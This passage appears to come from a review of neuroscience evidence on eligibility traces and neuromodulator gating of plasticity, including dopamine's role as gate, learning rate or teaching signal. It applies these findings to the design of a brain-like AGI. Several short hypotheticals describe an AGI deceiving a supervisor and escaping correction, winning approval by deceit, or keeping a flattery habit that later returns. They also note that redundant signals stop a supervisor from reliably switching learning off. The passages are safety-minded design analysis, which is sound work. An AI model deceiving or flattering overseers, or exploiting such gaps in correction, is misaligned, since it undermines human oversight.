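This differs from the basic equation, in which a negative third factor weakens a synapse that has a positive trace. In these experiments, the order of the spikes determined whether a synapse could be strengthened or weakened, and each chemical permitted only one of those changes. If a synapse had just helped its neuron to fire, noradrenaline could strengthen it, but serotonin could not weaken it.

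The effective chemicals vary by region. Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex, which receives little of it, but in the prefrontal cortex it raised the response to the "input first" fibres to 133%. Carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, converted neither trace in either region, but a long exposure to it before the pairing promoted LTD in the visual cortex. A chemical can therefore prepare a synapse for future learning even if it cannot convert an existing trace.

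The difference may depend on where the receptors are. The two receptors that convert traces in the visual cortex, one for noradrenaline and one for serotonin, attach to proteins at the synapse. When He and colleagues disrupted these attachments, the modulators no longer converted the traces, although a form of pairing that needs no added modulator still worked.

The experimenters delayed the puff to find out how long the traces last. To test strengthening, they used isoproterenol, a drug that activates one family of noradrenaline receptors. LTP was about half as large after a 5-second delay and absent after 10 seconds. The trace for weakening was shorter. According to Gerstner and colleagues, serotonin still produced LTD after 2.5 seconds but not after 5 seconds.

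These figures do not fit exponential decay very well. If half of a trace remains after 5 seconds, a quarter should remain after 10. Either the real trace fades more abruptly, or the remaining quarter was too small to detect or to trigger a lasting change. A designer would need to know which is true to predict when an old experience can no longer affect a weight.

He and colleagues acknowledged that high concentrations of a puffed chemical may not resemble conditions in a living brain, so they repeated the test with light that made fibres in the slice release their own noradrenaline or serotonin. This time they used 40 single pairings, 20 seconds apart, each followed by one second of light. The connections from these fibres changed in strength. Those from a control set of fibres, paired 10 seconds away from the light, did not. Both sets connected to the same neuron and received the same chemical,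 so the difference came from the timing. In a separate test, light just before the pairing also had no lasting effect.

The paper also shows in a simulation how unequal traces could make learning stop by itself. A network of 100 model neurons received a brief stimulus and, one second later, a reward. At the moment of reward, each weight changed in proportion to the strengthening trace minus the weakening trace. At first the neurons fired only during the stimulus, but after 70 trials they kept firing until shortly before the reward was due.

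To see why this settles, suppose for illustration that the strengthening trace has a ceiling of 1 and a time constant of 2 seconds, while the weakening trace has a ceiling of 1.5 and a time constant of 1 second. If the neurons stop firing 2 seconds before the reward, the traces decay to 0.37 and 0.20, so the connections strengthen and the firing lasts longer on the next trial. If the neurons are still firing when the reward arrives, the traces are 1 and 1.5, so the connections weaken. The traces are equal when firing stops about 0.8 seconds before the reward, so the weights stop changing at that point.

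In temporal-difference learning, by contrast, learning stops because the third factor falls to zero. In this simulation the reward signal stays just as strong after learning stops, so someone who monitored only that signal would wrongly conclude that the weights were still changing. The simulation assumes that the trace that weakens synapses has the higher maximum and that a reward releases both modulators together. He and colleagues did not test either assumption.

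### Dopamine and plateau potentials in the hippocampus

Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, studied synapses in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Without dopamine, these synapses followed ordinary STDP, strengthening if the input came 10 milliseconds before the postsynaptic spike and weakening if it came 20 milliseconds after. With dopamine, pairings that would have weakened a synapse strengthened it instead. Gerstner and colleagues report that this also happened when dopamine arrived up to a minute after the pairing, but not after half an hour, so the limit lies somewhere between the two.

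A one-minute trace is much longer than theorists wanted for learning single actions, because a reward would then reinforce a rat's wrong turns almost as much as its right ones.

This trace also lowers the weight if the third factor never comes, whereas in the basic rule the weight would stay the same. One could describe this by replacing M with M − 0.5, where M is 1 if dopamine arrives and 0 if it does not. The same trace then produces as much strengthening when dopamine arrives as weakening when it does not. If designers copied this mechanism as a gate, withholding approval would train the agent away from whatever it had just done, rather than leave it unchanged.

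Other experiments in the hippocampus replaced the neuromodulator with an electrical event. Many hippocampal neurons are "place cells", which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Sometimes such a neuron produces a plateau potential, a large and prolonged calcium spike in its dendrites. Bittner and colleagues found that a neuron can acquire a new preferred spot very quickly after plateaus there, whether they occur naturally or the experimenter triggers them. The plateau changes synapses that are active several seconds before or after it. This is called behavioural-timescale plasticity because it works over seconds, as behaviour does, rather than over milliseconds like STDP.

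Researchers disagree about whether this is a three-factor rule. Gerstner and colleagues suggest it can be read as one, because in the slice version of the experiment, ten pulses to the input fibres at 20 per second also raised the receiving neuron's voltage. Input and voltage could then be the first two factors, and the plateau the third. Cone and Shouval prefer a two-factor rule, drawing on experiments by Milstein and colleagues (2021). These suggest that the trace depends only on the input and the synapse's existing strength, not on whether the receiving neuron responded at the time.

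The disagreement is about what sets the trace, which an experiment could settle by preventing the receiving neuron from responding during the input. It is also unclear whether a plateau counts as a third factor, since it happens inside the receiving neuron and a third factor comes from outside both neurons. If another part of the brain determined when plateaus occurred, the plateau could carry an outside signal to the synapses. But if the neuron's ordinary inputs were enough to trigger a plateau, there would be no separate signal to control.

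In a maze, a trace set by input alone would mark the synapses for both the left turn and the right turn, which was the weakness in some early versions of the theory. A plateau solves this problem because it occurs in a particular neuron. If only the "turn left" neuron has one, the marked synapses on the "turn right" neuron do not change. Selection therefore happens when the plateau arrives rather than when the synapse is marked.

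In Cone and Shouval's model, the plateau does not determine the direction of change by itself either. Each input leaves one trace for strengthening and one for weakening, and what matters is how far each overlaps in time with the signal from the plateau. With weights between 0 and 1, the rule is:

change in weight = (1 − w) × strengthening overlap − w × weakening overlap

The weight stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

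w = strengthening overlap / (strengthening overlap + weakening overlap)

Suppose the overlaps are 3 and 1 for an input active near the time of the plateau. The weight then settles at 0.75, so the same plateau strengthens a synapse that starts at 0.2 and weakens one that starts at 0.9. For an input active several seconds away from the plateau, the overlaps might be 1 and 4, and the weight would settle at 0.2.

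Repeated plateaus in one place can therefore erase what a neuron learned elsewhere. In one simulation, the neuron started with a preference for a spot 7 seconds' run from the plateau. Over repeated laps, that preference faded as a new one grew. An old preference farther from the plateau takes longer to fade because its traces overlap less with the plateau signal. The model also predicts that a mouse that runs faster during learning will develop a wider preferred area, since a trace of fixed duration spans a longer distance.

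### A mark that lasts an hour

Consolidation, the process that makes a provisional weight change last, involves a much longer-lived mark. According to the synaptic tagging and capture hypothesis, joint activity at a synapse sets a "tag" that fades over about an hour. If something triggers the synapse's neuron to make new proteins during that hour, the tagged synapse captures them and keeps its new strength. Gerstner and colleagues treat this as another three-factor rule, in which a neuromodulator such as dopamine is the third factor. They note that the tag's duration in slices agrees with experiments on fear learning in animals.

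Apart from duration, synaptic tagging differs from a silent eligibility trace mainly in that the weight changes before the third factor arrives. In tagging experiments, the weight rises within minutes of the activity, then falls back over the hour if the third factor doesn't arrive. For example, suppose a rat finds food in a new place and something exciting happens half an hour later. Under tagging, the rat can use the memory of the food in the meantime, and whether it keeps that memory depends on the exciting event. Designers of value updates might copy this kind of trial period, but a bad update can already affect behaviour during it.

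### Comparing the time windows

The windows below are only roughly comparable because the experiments define delay differently. Yagishita measured it from the start of a one-second train to the start of a 0.3-second burst, while He and colleagues measured it from the end of a 20-second train to the start of a 10-second puff.

| Region | Modulator or other signal | Direction of change | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
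| Striatum (nucleus accumbens) | Dopamine | Strengthening | 0.3 to 2 seconds from the start of pairing, significant at 0.6 and 1 second |
| Visual cortex | Noradrenaline, or isoproterenol in the delay tests | Strengthening | Up to 5 seconds after pairing, but not 10 |
| Visual cortex | Serotonin | Weakening | Up to 2.5 seconds after pairing, but not 5 |
| Prefrontal cortex | Dopamine or noradrenaline | Strengthening | Effective immediately after pairing |
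| Hippocampus | Dopamine | Strengthening in place of weakening | Up to 1 minute after pairing, but not 30 |
| Hippocampus (place cells) | Plateau potential | Either, depending partly on the present weight | Several seconds before or after the input |
| Hippocampus (tagging) | Dopamine, through new proteins | Makes a provisional change last | About an hour |

Nearly all the time windows for neuromodulators come from brain slices. Slice experiments can show that a synapse is able to keep a trace, but not that an animal learns anything from the result. The experimenter also controls the timing and dose of the neuromodulator. In a living animal, a reward might release too little noradrenaline at a given synapse, or release it too late. The synapse may also be active again before the reward comes, which would lay new traces over the old one. Experiments that keep the synapse quiet during the delay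 cannot measure this interference.

Hong, Mesik and colleagues (2022), in *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*, tested the cortical result in living animals. As in the slices, noradrenaline strengthened the visual cortex's responses and serotonin weakened them. This makes it much less likely that the two traces are an artefact of the slice. But the cortex's response is a less direct measure of any single synapse than a recording from one neuron, so the slice experiments remain the better evidence for the trace itself.

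Behavioural evidence suggests that eligibility traces lasting a few seconds only partly explain how animals learn from delayed rewards. Yagishita's thesis cites a 1985 experiment in which stimulating an animal's reward circuit strongly reinforced an action only if it followed the action within about a second. Yet animals trained for several days can learn from rewards that arrive about 20 seconds late. Yagishita suggests that this slower learning involves other regions, such as the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex.

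An engineer could give an artificial synapse a trace of any length, but a longer trace alone would not let a supervisor properly correct a deception discovered three days later. With a time constant of three days, 37% of the deception's trace would remain at discovery, while an honest answer given an hour earlier would keep 99% of its trace. The correction would therefore affect the honest answer more than the deception.

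## Does dopamine open a gate, set the learning rate or teach the value?

The experiments on eligibility traces show when dopamine must reach a synapse, but not what it does there. In the rule for a gated value update, weight change = η × G × δ × e, the synapse supplies the trace e. Dopamine could supply any of the other three terms: the gate G, which permits learning, the learning rate η, or the error δ, which is the teaching signal.

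The three accounts differ most clearly in what they predict extra dopamine will do after a disappointment. Removing dopamine can't distinguish them, because each treats dopamine as one factor in a product, and the product is zero if any factor is missing. Adding dopamine after a pleasant surprise can't distinguish them either, because all three then predict upward learning.

| Account | No dopamine | Extra dopamine after a pleasant surprise | Extra dopamine after a disappointment |
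|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | No learning | Upward learning goes ahead | Downward learning goes ahead |
| Learning rate | Little or no learning | A larger upward change | A larger downward change |
| Teaching signal | No learning, or a downward change if dopamine falls below its usual level | A larger upward change | A smaller downward change, or an upward one |

### Dopamine as permission

The evidence that dopamine gates plasticity comes mainly from slices of striatum. Pawlak and Kerr (2008), in *Dopamine Receptor Activation Is Required for Corticostriatal Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, paired input from the cortex with single spikes in striatal neurons and found ordinary STDP. Blocking the D1 family of dopamine receptors with a drug prevented synapses from either strengthening or weakening. Spike order therefore set the direction of the change, while dopamine determined whether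 any change occurred. Shen and colleagues (2008) also found that STDP in the striatum depends on dopamine receptors. A theoretical paper, *The computational nature of memory modification*, describes dopamine as also gating plasticity in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats.

These results show that dopamine is necessary, but not that it carries a teaching signal. A drug that blocks receptors for the whole experiment blocks the effects of the brief rises and dips in dopamine that would carry such a signal, along with those of the baseline level, so it can't show what the rises and dips do on their own.

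### Dopamine as teacher

In the standard account, dopamine carries the reward prediction error to the striatum. There it modulates the plasticity of inputs from the cortex, as *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes. Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys are the classic evidence for this signal. The best evidence that learning follows the error comes from blocking, an experimental design that involves no drugs.

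1. The experimenter plays a tone before each reward until the animal expects the reward. If the reward is worth 1, the tone's value rises to 1.
2. A light now comes on with the tone, and the same reward follows. The tone already predicts all of it, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no value.
3. The experimenter shows the light alone. The animal hardly responds, although the light has preceded the reward many times.

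An animal that skips the first step does learn about the light. Its error starts at 1, and if it learns about both cues equally fast, each cue ends up with a value of about 0.5. Since both animals saw the light and the reward together equally often, pairing alone cannot explain the difference.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons during a version of this experiment with pictures and juice. The neurons came to respond to a picture that had accompanied unexpected juice, but much less to one that had accompanied juice the monkey already expected. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) supplied the missing signal by using light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during the second step, just as the expected reward arrived. The rats learned about the added cue after all, an effect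 called unblocking.

Unblocking is a problem for the learning-rate account, because doubling the learning rate has no effect when the error is zero. It is less of a problem for the permission account, in which dopamine opens a gate on Hebbian learning, because the artificial burst would let the added cue's trace strengthen the synapse without any error. The permission account has more trouble explaining decreases in value. Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons mimics a negative prediction error. Closing a gate could not do this, because it would leave the weight unchanged.

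Even if dopamine is a teaching signal, it may not teach value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events follow which. The rats associated cues with the events that came next, whether those were rewards or other cues with no value, but the cues did not acquire value themselves.

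Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, reached a similar conclusion by presenting the reward before the cue. Animals trained in this order learn that the cue goes with that particular reward and that no more of it is coming for now. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue abolished both kinds of learning. If dopamine errors also teach facts of this kind, a gate that cut off the dopamine signal would stop the agent learning facts as well as desires, including the facts about Kampala that the gate was supposed to let it learn.

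### Dopamine as learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, tested what extra dopamine does when the error tends to be negative. Thirsty mice with their heads held still heard a half-second tone, and a drop of sweetened water arrived one second after it ended. The water came whatever they did, but over 800 trials they became quicker at collecting it, by licking before it arrived and reacting faster when it did.

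In the nine mice that learned without artificial stimulation, the more strongly dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) responded to the first hundred rewards, the less the mice later prepared for rewards (the correlation was −0.85). If that response were the prediction error that drives learning, a larger response should have produced more learning.

The researchers' model, called ACTR, learns what to do without first learning a value for each situation. Its error compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how quickly it expected to. A separate dopamine-like signal sets how much of this error the model corrects on each trial. That signal is large when the reward causes a big change in the mouse's actions or in the sensory input driving them. The model performed significantly worse when the researchers made the dopamine-like signal carry the error instead.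 It also performed worse with a constant learning rate.

The main experiment uses a bias in the errors. If a mouse is already licking when the water arrives, it is close to its best time, and random variation mostly makes it slower than expected, so the average error on these trials is negative. If it isn't licking, it can hardly get slower, and the average error is positive.

Suppose the averages are −0.2 on licking trials and +0.2 on the others, and the two kinds of trial are equally common, so they cancel. If dopamine sets the learning rate, doubling the rate only on licking trials gives −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, and the mouse should learn to lick less. Doubling it only on the other trials gives −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, and the mouse should lick more. If extra dopamine instead acts as a positive error of, say, 0.5, adding it on licking trials changes their average from −0.2 to +0.3, and the mouse should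 lick more.

Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials with licking, and six only on trials without licking. The first group came to lick less before the water arrived and the second group more, as the learning-rate account predicts. The effect is the same as in the bakery example, where the gate opened wider for pleasant surprises.

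The result reversed when the stimulation was much stronger. Four new mice received longer, stronger bursts on licking trials, and they licked more. In another experiment, mice saw a flash of light one second before a burst of artificially stimulated dopamine, with no water. After about 750 pairings, the flash triggered a dopamine response in mice given bursts more than five times the size of a natural reward response, but not in mice given bursts of natural size.

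Coddington and colleagues point out that such strong stimulation is common in the field, so some experiments in which artificial dopamine appeared to teach value may have used more dopamine than a reward releases. However, their groups were small, they tested only one task, and the model could account for strong stimulation only after its designers let large bursts bias the error as well as the learning rate. Dudman also reports, in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, that stimulation of natural strength at the time of reward can establish and maintain reward-seeking, which a higher learning rate alone doesn't obviously explain.

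Dopamine can also affect how fast an animal learns later. Animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already encountered many times without consequence, an effect called latent inhibition. According to *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (2022), raising or lowering the dopamine response during those early exposures shifted later learning in either direction. The exposures involved no reward, so the dopamine response looks more like a novelty signal than a reward prediction error.

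### Why the amount of dopamine matters

Slice experiments had already suggested that dopamine's effect depends on its concentration. Reynolds and Wickens (2002), in *Dopamine-dependent plasticity of corticostriatal synapses*, summarised the evidence as a curve. Without dopamine, activity does not change the synapse. Low dopamine produces LTD, an intermediate level produces no change and a high level produces LTP.

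On this curve, one chemical can be both a gate and a teaching signal. Number the four levels 0 to 3 and suppose the usual level is 2. A burst to 3 strengthens the synapse and a dip to 1 weakens it, as a prediction error should. At 0 the gate is shut and the synapse does not change. The effect of a burst also depends on the level it starts from. If a disease or a drug lowers the usual level to 1, the same burst reaches only 2 and has no effect, while ordinary activity weakens the synapse even when nothing disappointing has happened.

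The type of receptor also matters. In the striatum, D1 and D2 receptors are mostly on different neurons. The D1 neurons broadly promote actions, while the D2 neurons broadly suppress them. Yagishita's dopamine-timing experiments covered only the D1 neurons. In *Dopamine D2 receptors in discrimination learning and spine enlargement*, Iino, Sawada and colleagues (2020) found that dips in dopamine as short as 0.4 seconds allowed spines on the D2 neurons to grow. In live mice, learning that a tone meant reward depended on D1 receptors, and the mice at first responded to other tones too. They needed the dopamine dip to learn that another tone brought no reward.

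This suggests that dopamine could gate plasticity at each synapse and still act as a teaching signal overall. At a single synapse, dopamine may only permit strengthening, with a rise permitting it in D1 neurons and a fall permitting it in D2 neurons. Because the two groups have opposite effects on behaviour, a rise would make an action more likely and a fall would make it less likely. Shen and colleagues' results complicate this account, since both kinds of neuron could strengthen and weaken their synapses.

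Serotonin seems to oppose dopamine. In *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2024) found that rewards raise dopamine and lower serotonin in the mouse nucleus accumbens. Weakening either response impaired learning modestly, but weakening both disrupted it severely. Artificially producing both responses reinforced behaviour more strongly than producing either one alone. Measuring only dopamine therefore misses part of the signal that reaches the synapse.

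### Learning backwards from the reward

In a fourth account, *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reject the reward prediction error altogether. They propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward for what preceded it, rather than by predicting what will follow a cue. In their algorithm, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR, pronounced "anchor"), dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding because the event is rewarding or leads to something rewarding.

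The animal can still make predictions, by converting its backward-looking memory with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a woman smells bread on 100 mornings and gets a superb loaf on 10 of them. The smell comes before every superb loaf, so the probability in her backward-looking memory is 1. Her prediction that a superb loaf will follow the smell is 1 × 10/100, or 10%. If the bakery stops making superb loaves, P(reward) falls to zero and so does her prediction. Her backward-looking memory stays at 1 because no new loaf has contradicted it.

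Jeong and colleagues compared the two theories in eleven tests, measuring dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. A prediction error should be largest at first and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, a cue stopped bringing reward. The mice stopped licking, but the cue kept triggering dopamine release.

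In a further test, one cue predicted a second, which predicted the reward. The experimenters kept dopamine neurons inhibited from the second cue until the reward. The version of temporal-difference learning they simulated predicted that the mice's behaviour would show no learning and that the dopamine response to the first cue would be strongly negative. Every mouse learned, and the dopamine response to the first cue was positive.

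Temporal-difference predictions depend on which states the animal distinguishes, such as "two seconds after the tone" or "waiting between trials". Jeong and colleagues admit they could not rule out every possible set of states. They regard this flexibility in choosing states as a weakness of temporal-difference theory, since a defender could always propose another set.

Defenders of prediction error have since proposed one and tested it. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice on an odour, A, that was followed by water 75% of the time. They then added water on previously blank trials. This extra water came without warning in one group and after a new odour, C, in the other. In both groups the chance of water without odour A rose from zero to 50%, so the usual measure of how much A matters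 fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The backward-looking measure that Qian and colleagues calculated was also the same for both groups.

The two groups of mice nevertheless behaved differently. Anticipatory licking to odour A fell when the extra water was unannounced, but not when odour C announced it. The dopamine response to A fell in both groups, but much less when odour C announced the water.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this if waiting between trials is a state with its own value. The response to an odour is then roughly the value after the odour arrives minus the value of waiting. If these are 0.7 and 0.1, the response is 0.6. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, perhaps to 0.4, so the response falls to 0.3. When odour C announces the water, waiting by itself still has little value, so the response to A stays near 0.6.

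The choice of states matters, because a version with a perfect internal clock wrongly predicted a fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks, which retain information about past inputs, to make temporal-difference predictions. The networks developed states similar to those in the best hand-designed model, which partly answers the complaint that defenders of the temporal-difference account can choose whatever states they need.

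The dispute also covers experiments in rats. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues paired two cues with different foods and also gave one of the foods without a cue. The rats' approach behaviour weakened only for the cue paired with that food. Qian and colleagues dispute earlier claims that only ANCCR can explain results of this kind. Their own experiment is good evidence against the simple backward-looking measure, but it does not by itself explain why the response to random sugar drops grew.

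### Two experiments from 2026

ANCCR makes the odd prediction that, if a memory is about what came before rewards, only a reward without the cue can erase it. A preprint by Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested this in mice that had learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar. Another also heard tone A without sugar, but with tone B still bringing sugar in between. After the mice had stopped responding to both tones, the original rewards returned.

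The first group started responding to tone A again within a few trials, so the old memory had survived. The second group took as long to relearn A as it had to learn it the first time, and 40% of those mice never responded to A again. In another group, the experimenters suppressed dopamine for 5 seconds when sugar followed tone B. These mice relearned tone A quickly, so suppressing the dopamine response to a reward unrelated to A had preserved the memory of A.

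Jeong and colleagues describe this as dopamine gating learning, but it does not fit easily with the basic three-factor rule. In another group, the rewards after tone B erased the memory of A even though they came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A. A trace lasting seconds or minutes could not have marked the synapses for A that long. Either the reward somehow reactivated the memory of A, or the brain stores such memories in a way that the rule doesn't describe. Some models based on prediction error explain part of the evidence. One reproduced the difference between the first two groups but not the effect of suppressing dopamine, a failure that, according to the preprint, could be due to details of the model's implementation.

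*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what sets the learning rate. Mice heard a tone before each drop of sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The mice with short gaps needed 94 trials on average to learn, and those with long gaps needed about 9. Both groups learned in the same total training time, even though the long-gap group received about a tenth as many rewards. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with short gaps and about 4 with long gaps. The number of trials needed was inversely proportional to the gap for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, but not at an hour, when mice took 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

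ANCCR predicts this pattern because it updates associations only when rewards occur, and rarer updates must be larger to cover the same stretch of experience. The temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested fit the data much worse, scoring 445.5 against ANCCR's 347.2 on a measure where lower is better. When they made its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, its score improved to 352.7, although it still got some details wrong, including the final size of the dopamine responses. Most of the original gap in fit came from the model's lack of a rule for the learning rate, so the result does not show that animals learn without prediction errors.

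The evidence doesn't support a single role for dopamine. Dopamine is necessary for much of the plasticity in the striatum, and it can act as a teaching signal, at least when it dips or when an artificial burst is large. Coddington's experiment shows that a moderate increase in dopamine can act like a higher learning rate instead. Differences in receptors, regions and concentrations may explain some of the disagreement.

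### If one signal both permits and directs

An engineer can store the gate and the error as separate numbers, so an AGI need not inherit dopamine's ambiguity. If the engineer instead copied dopamine as a single signal that followed Reynolds and Wickens's curve, turning the signal down to stop learning would take it through the range in which it weakens synapses. A signal left low but not off would then erode the AGI's values instead of preserving them.

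When the signals are separate, a supervisor can also go wrong by treating the gate as a reward. Suppose an AGI admits a mistake, expects approval worth 1 and receives only 0.6, so the error is −0.4. The supervisor wants to encourage honesty and opens the gate from half to full to strengthen the learning. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a trace of 1, the value of admitting mistakes falls by 0.04 instead of 0.02. Coddington's mice learned to lick less for the same reason. To encourage the admission, the supervisor would have to change the reward.

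Designers could adapt the mouse experiment to check that a gate doesn't determine whether values rise or fall. They would open the gate wider only when errors were negative and see whether the values fell faster. If the values rose, the gate would be acting as a reward, as very strong dopamine stimulation seems to do. A fixed upper limit on the gate might help to prevent this. Nobody has tried this test or the limit on a brain-like AGI.

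Opening the gate less often might not slow value learning either. If the AGI's learning rate followed Burke's rule, approving one action in ten instead of every action would make each approval change its values ten times as much, so it would learn just as fast. A single approval obtained by deceit would also do ten times the damage.

Finally, a closed gate could preserve a desire that seems to have gone. Suppose an AGI stops flattering people because flattery no longer earns approval. If it learns as Jeong's mice did, the old association survives, and the flattery could return after a few successes. Approval earned without flattery would erase the association only if the gate were open when the approval arrived.

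## How do acetylcholine and noradrenaline switch plasticity on and off?

The cortex gets most of its noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus and most of its acetylcholine from the basal forebrain, a group of neurons beneath the cortex that includes the nucleus basalis. Theorists rarely treat either chemical as a reward prediction error, so both look more promising than dopamine as models for a pure gate. But in experiments they sometimes also set the direction of learning, and acetylcholine has opposite effects in different regions.

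### Permission in the visual cortex

Seol, Ziburkus and colleagues (2007), in *Neuromodulators Control the Polarity of Spike-Timing-Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, studied slices of visual cortex from three-week-old rats. They paired input to a neuron with a burst of four spikes, varying the order and interval. In ordinary salt solution, the pairings had no lasting effect. They then added drugs that activate particular receptors, including isoproterenol, which acts on the β family of noradrenaline receptors, and another drug that acts on M1, a type of acetylcholine receptor. Pairing in isoproterenol raised the synapses' response to about 145% of its original size.

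A later review, *Timing is not Everything* by Pawlak, Wickens and colleagues (2010), describes the results for every combination. Alfredo Kirkwood co-wrote both papers, so the review is not an independent check.

| Receptors activated | Input before spikes | Spikes before input |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No lasting change | No lasting change |
| β noradrenaline receptors | Strengthening | Strengthening |
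| M1 acetylcholine receptors | Weakening | Weakening |
| Both | Strengthening | Weakening |

Without either drug, the synapses do not change, and with both, they follow ordinary STDP. But the drugs do more than gate plasticity. When only one is present, the direction of change depends on which drug it is, not on the order of the spikes. An engineer who copied this arrangement would have to keep the two signals in balance, because an excess of either would push weights one way regardless of the agent's experience.

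In He and colleagues' experiments on eligibility traces, also in visual cortex, noradrenaline instead strengthened only the synapses whose input had come before the spikes. The most likely reason for the difference is that He and colleagues applied noradrenaline just after the pairing, while Seol and colleagues had it present during the pairing. If so, noradrenaline can determine the direction of the change only if it is already present when the two neurons fire. After that, it can only act on the direction the spikes have set.

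Seol and colleagues traced the effect to glutamate receptors. Each drug triggers enzymes that attach phosphate groups to these receptors, at one site for strengthening and another for weakening. The phosphate groups then act as tags that allow a pairing to strengthen or weaken the synapse.

The tags also outlast the drugs. When the experimenters rinsed a drug out of the slice before making the pairings, the synapses still changed in the direction the drug had permitted. Pawlak and colleagues compare this to an eligibility trace in reverse, in which the neuromodulator leaves a fading mark that later activity uses. This gate therefore closes slowly, and much of the learning it lets through is unrelated to the event that opened it. Suppose a supervisor fully opens an AGI's gate for a one-minute lesson, and the gate then closes with a time constant of ten minutes. The closing gate lets through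 as much learning as ten more minutes fully open would, so only about a tenth of the total comes from the lesson.

### Doses, substitutes and spare keys

Unlike drugs that activate a single type of receptor, natural noradrenaline binds to several types, and it binds more readily to the α1 type than to the β type. According to the review *Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity*, a low concentration in visual cortex produces only weakening, while a high concentration produces ordinary STDP. As noradrenaline falls from a high concentration, it therefore passes through a range in which active synapses weaken, rather than gradually shutting off plasticity. Dopamine passes through a similar range on Reynolds and Wickens's curve.

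More than one type of receptor can also enable LTD. In *Multiple Receptors Coupled to Phospholipase C Gate Long-Term Depression in Visual Cortex*, Choi, Chang and colleagues (2005) examined three receptors, one each for noradrenaline, acetylcholine and glutamate, and found that LTD failed only when they inactivated all three. LTP did not need any of them. Research on living animals suggests a similar overlap between noradrenaline and acetylcholine. The review *Dynamic Brains and the Changing Rules of Neuroplasticity* describes early work in which the visual cortex of young animals seemed to need noradrenaline to adjust to the input from each eye. Later experimenters found that this plasticity was reduced only if they impaired the acetylcholine system as well.

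This redundancy protects an animal from losing the ability to learn, but it is a defect in a safety device. If any of three signals can enable plasticity, a supervisor who controls only one of them can turn plasticity on but cannot be sure of turning it off.

Some synapses show STDP without an added neuromodulator. Other laboratories have found this in cortical slices, and it is also true of the hippocampus. There, noradrenaline and dopamine relax the conditions for learning, which is more like adjusting the learning rate than switching plasticity on or off. Pawlak and colleagues cite an experiment in which noradrenaline widened the range of intervals between input and spike that produced LTP by about 15 milliseconds. Dopamine had a similar effect in cultured hippocampal neurons and also cut the number of pairings needed for LTP from about 60 to fewer than 10.

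All the STDP experiments in that 2010 review used slices or cultured cells. *Pull-push neuromodulation of cortical plasticity enables rapid bi-directional shifts in ocular dominance* reports an experiment in living mice. The experimenters anaesthetised each mouse, showed patterns to one eye for an hour and injected a drug that activated either β noradrenaline receptors or a type of serotonin receptor. Afterwards they kept the mouse in the dark so that ordinary vision could not interfere. The hour of viewing shifted the balance between the eyes in either direction, depending on the drug. Because the injections reached the whole body, the experiment is poor evidence about where the drugs acted, but it makes it unlikely that neuromodulators control the direction of plasticity only in slices.

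### Retuning the auditory cortex

The best evidence that a neuromodulatory system can gate learning without directing it comes from studies of hearing. Each neuron in the primary auditory cortex responds best to certain tones, and together the neurons form a map of pitch. In *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity*, Kilgard and Merzenich (1998) played sounds to adult rats while stimulating the nucleus basalis with an electrode. The map changed massively. Depending on the sounds, neurons came to respond to a narrower range of tones, a wider range or the same range as before.

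In another experiment, Kilgard and Merzenich used trains of brief tones. Neurons in this area generally cannot keep up with more than 12 tones a second. The rats heard the trains 300 to 400 times a day for 20 to 25 days, always paired with the same kind of stimulation. Trains of 15 tones a second raised the fastest rate the neurons could follow, while trains of 5 tones a second markedly weakened their response to fast trains. The direction of change therefore depended on the sounds rather than on the stimulation.

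This is how a designer would want G to behave in the rule for a gated value update. It is less certain that acetylcholine was responsible, since an electrode in the nucleus basalis also excites neurons that release other transmitters. Ramanathan and colleagues (2009) list many experiments in which destroying the basal forebrain's acetylcholine neurons prevented maps from changing. They also cite a contrary result from Kamke and colleagues (2005), who found that the auditory map reorganised after damage to the ear even in animals that had lost most of the acetylcholine from these neurons. Partial hearing loss changes the input to the cortex drastically and permanently, so it may be strong enough to cause plasticity without a gating signal.

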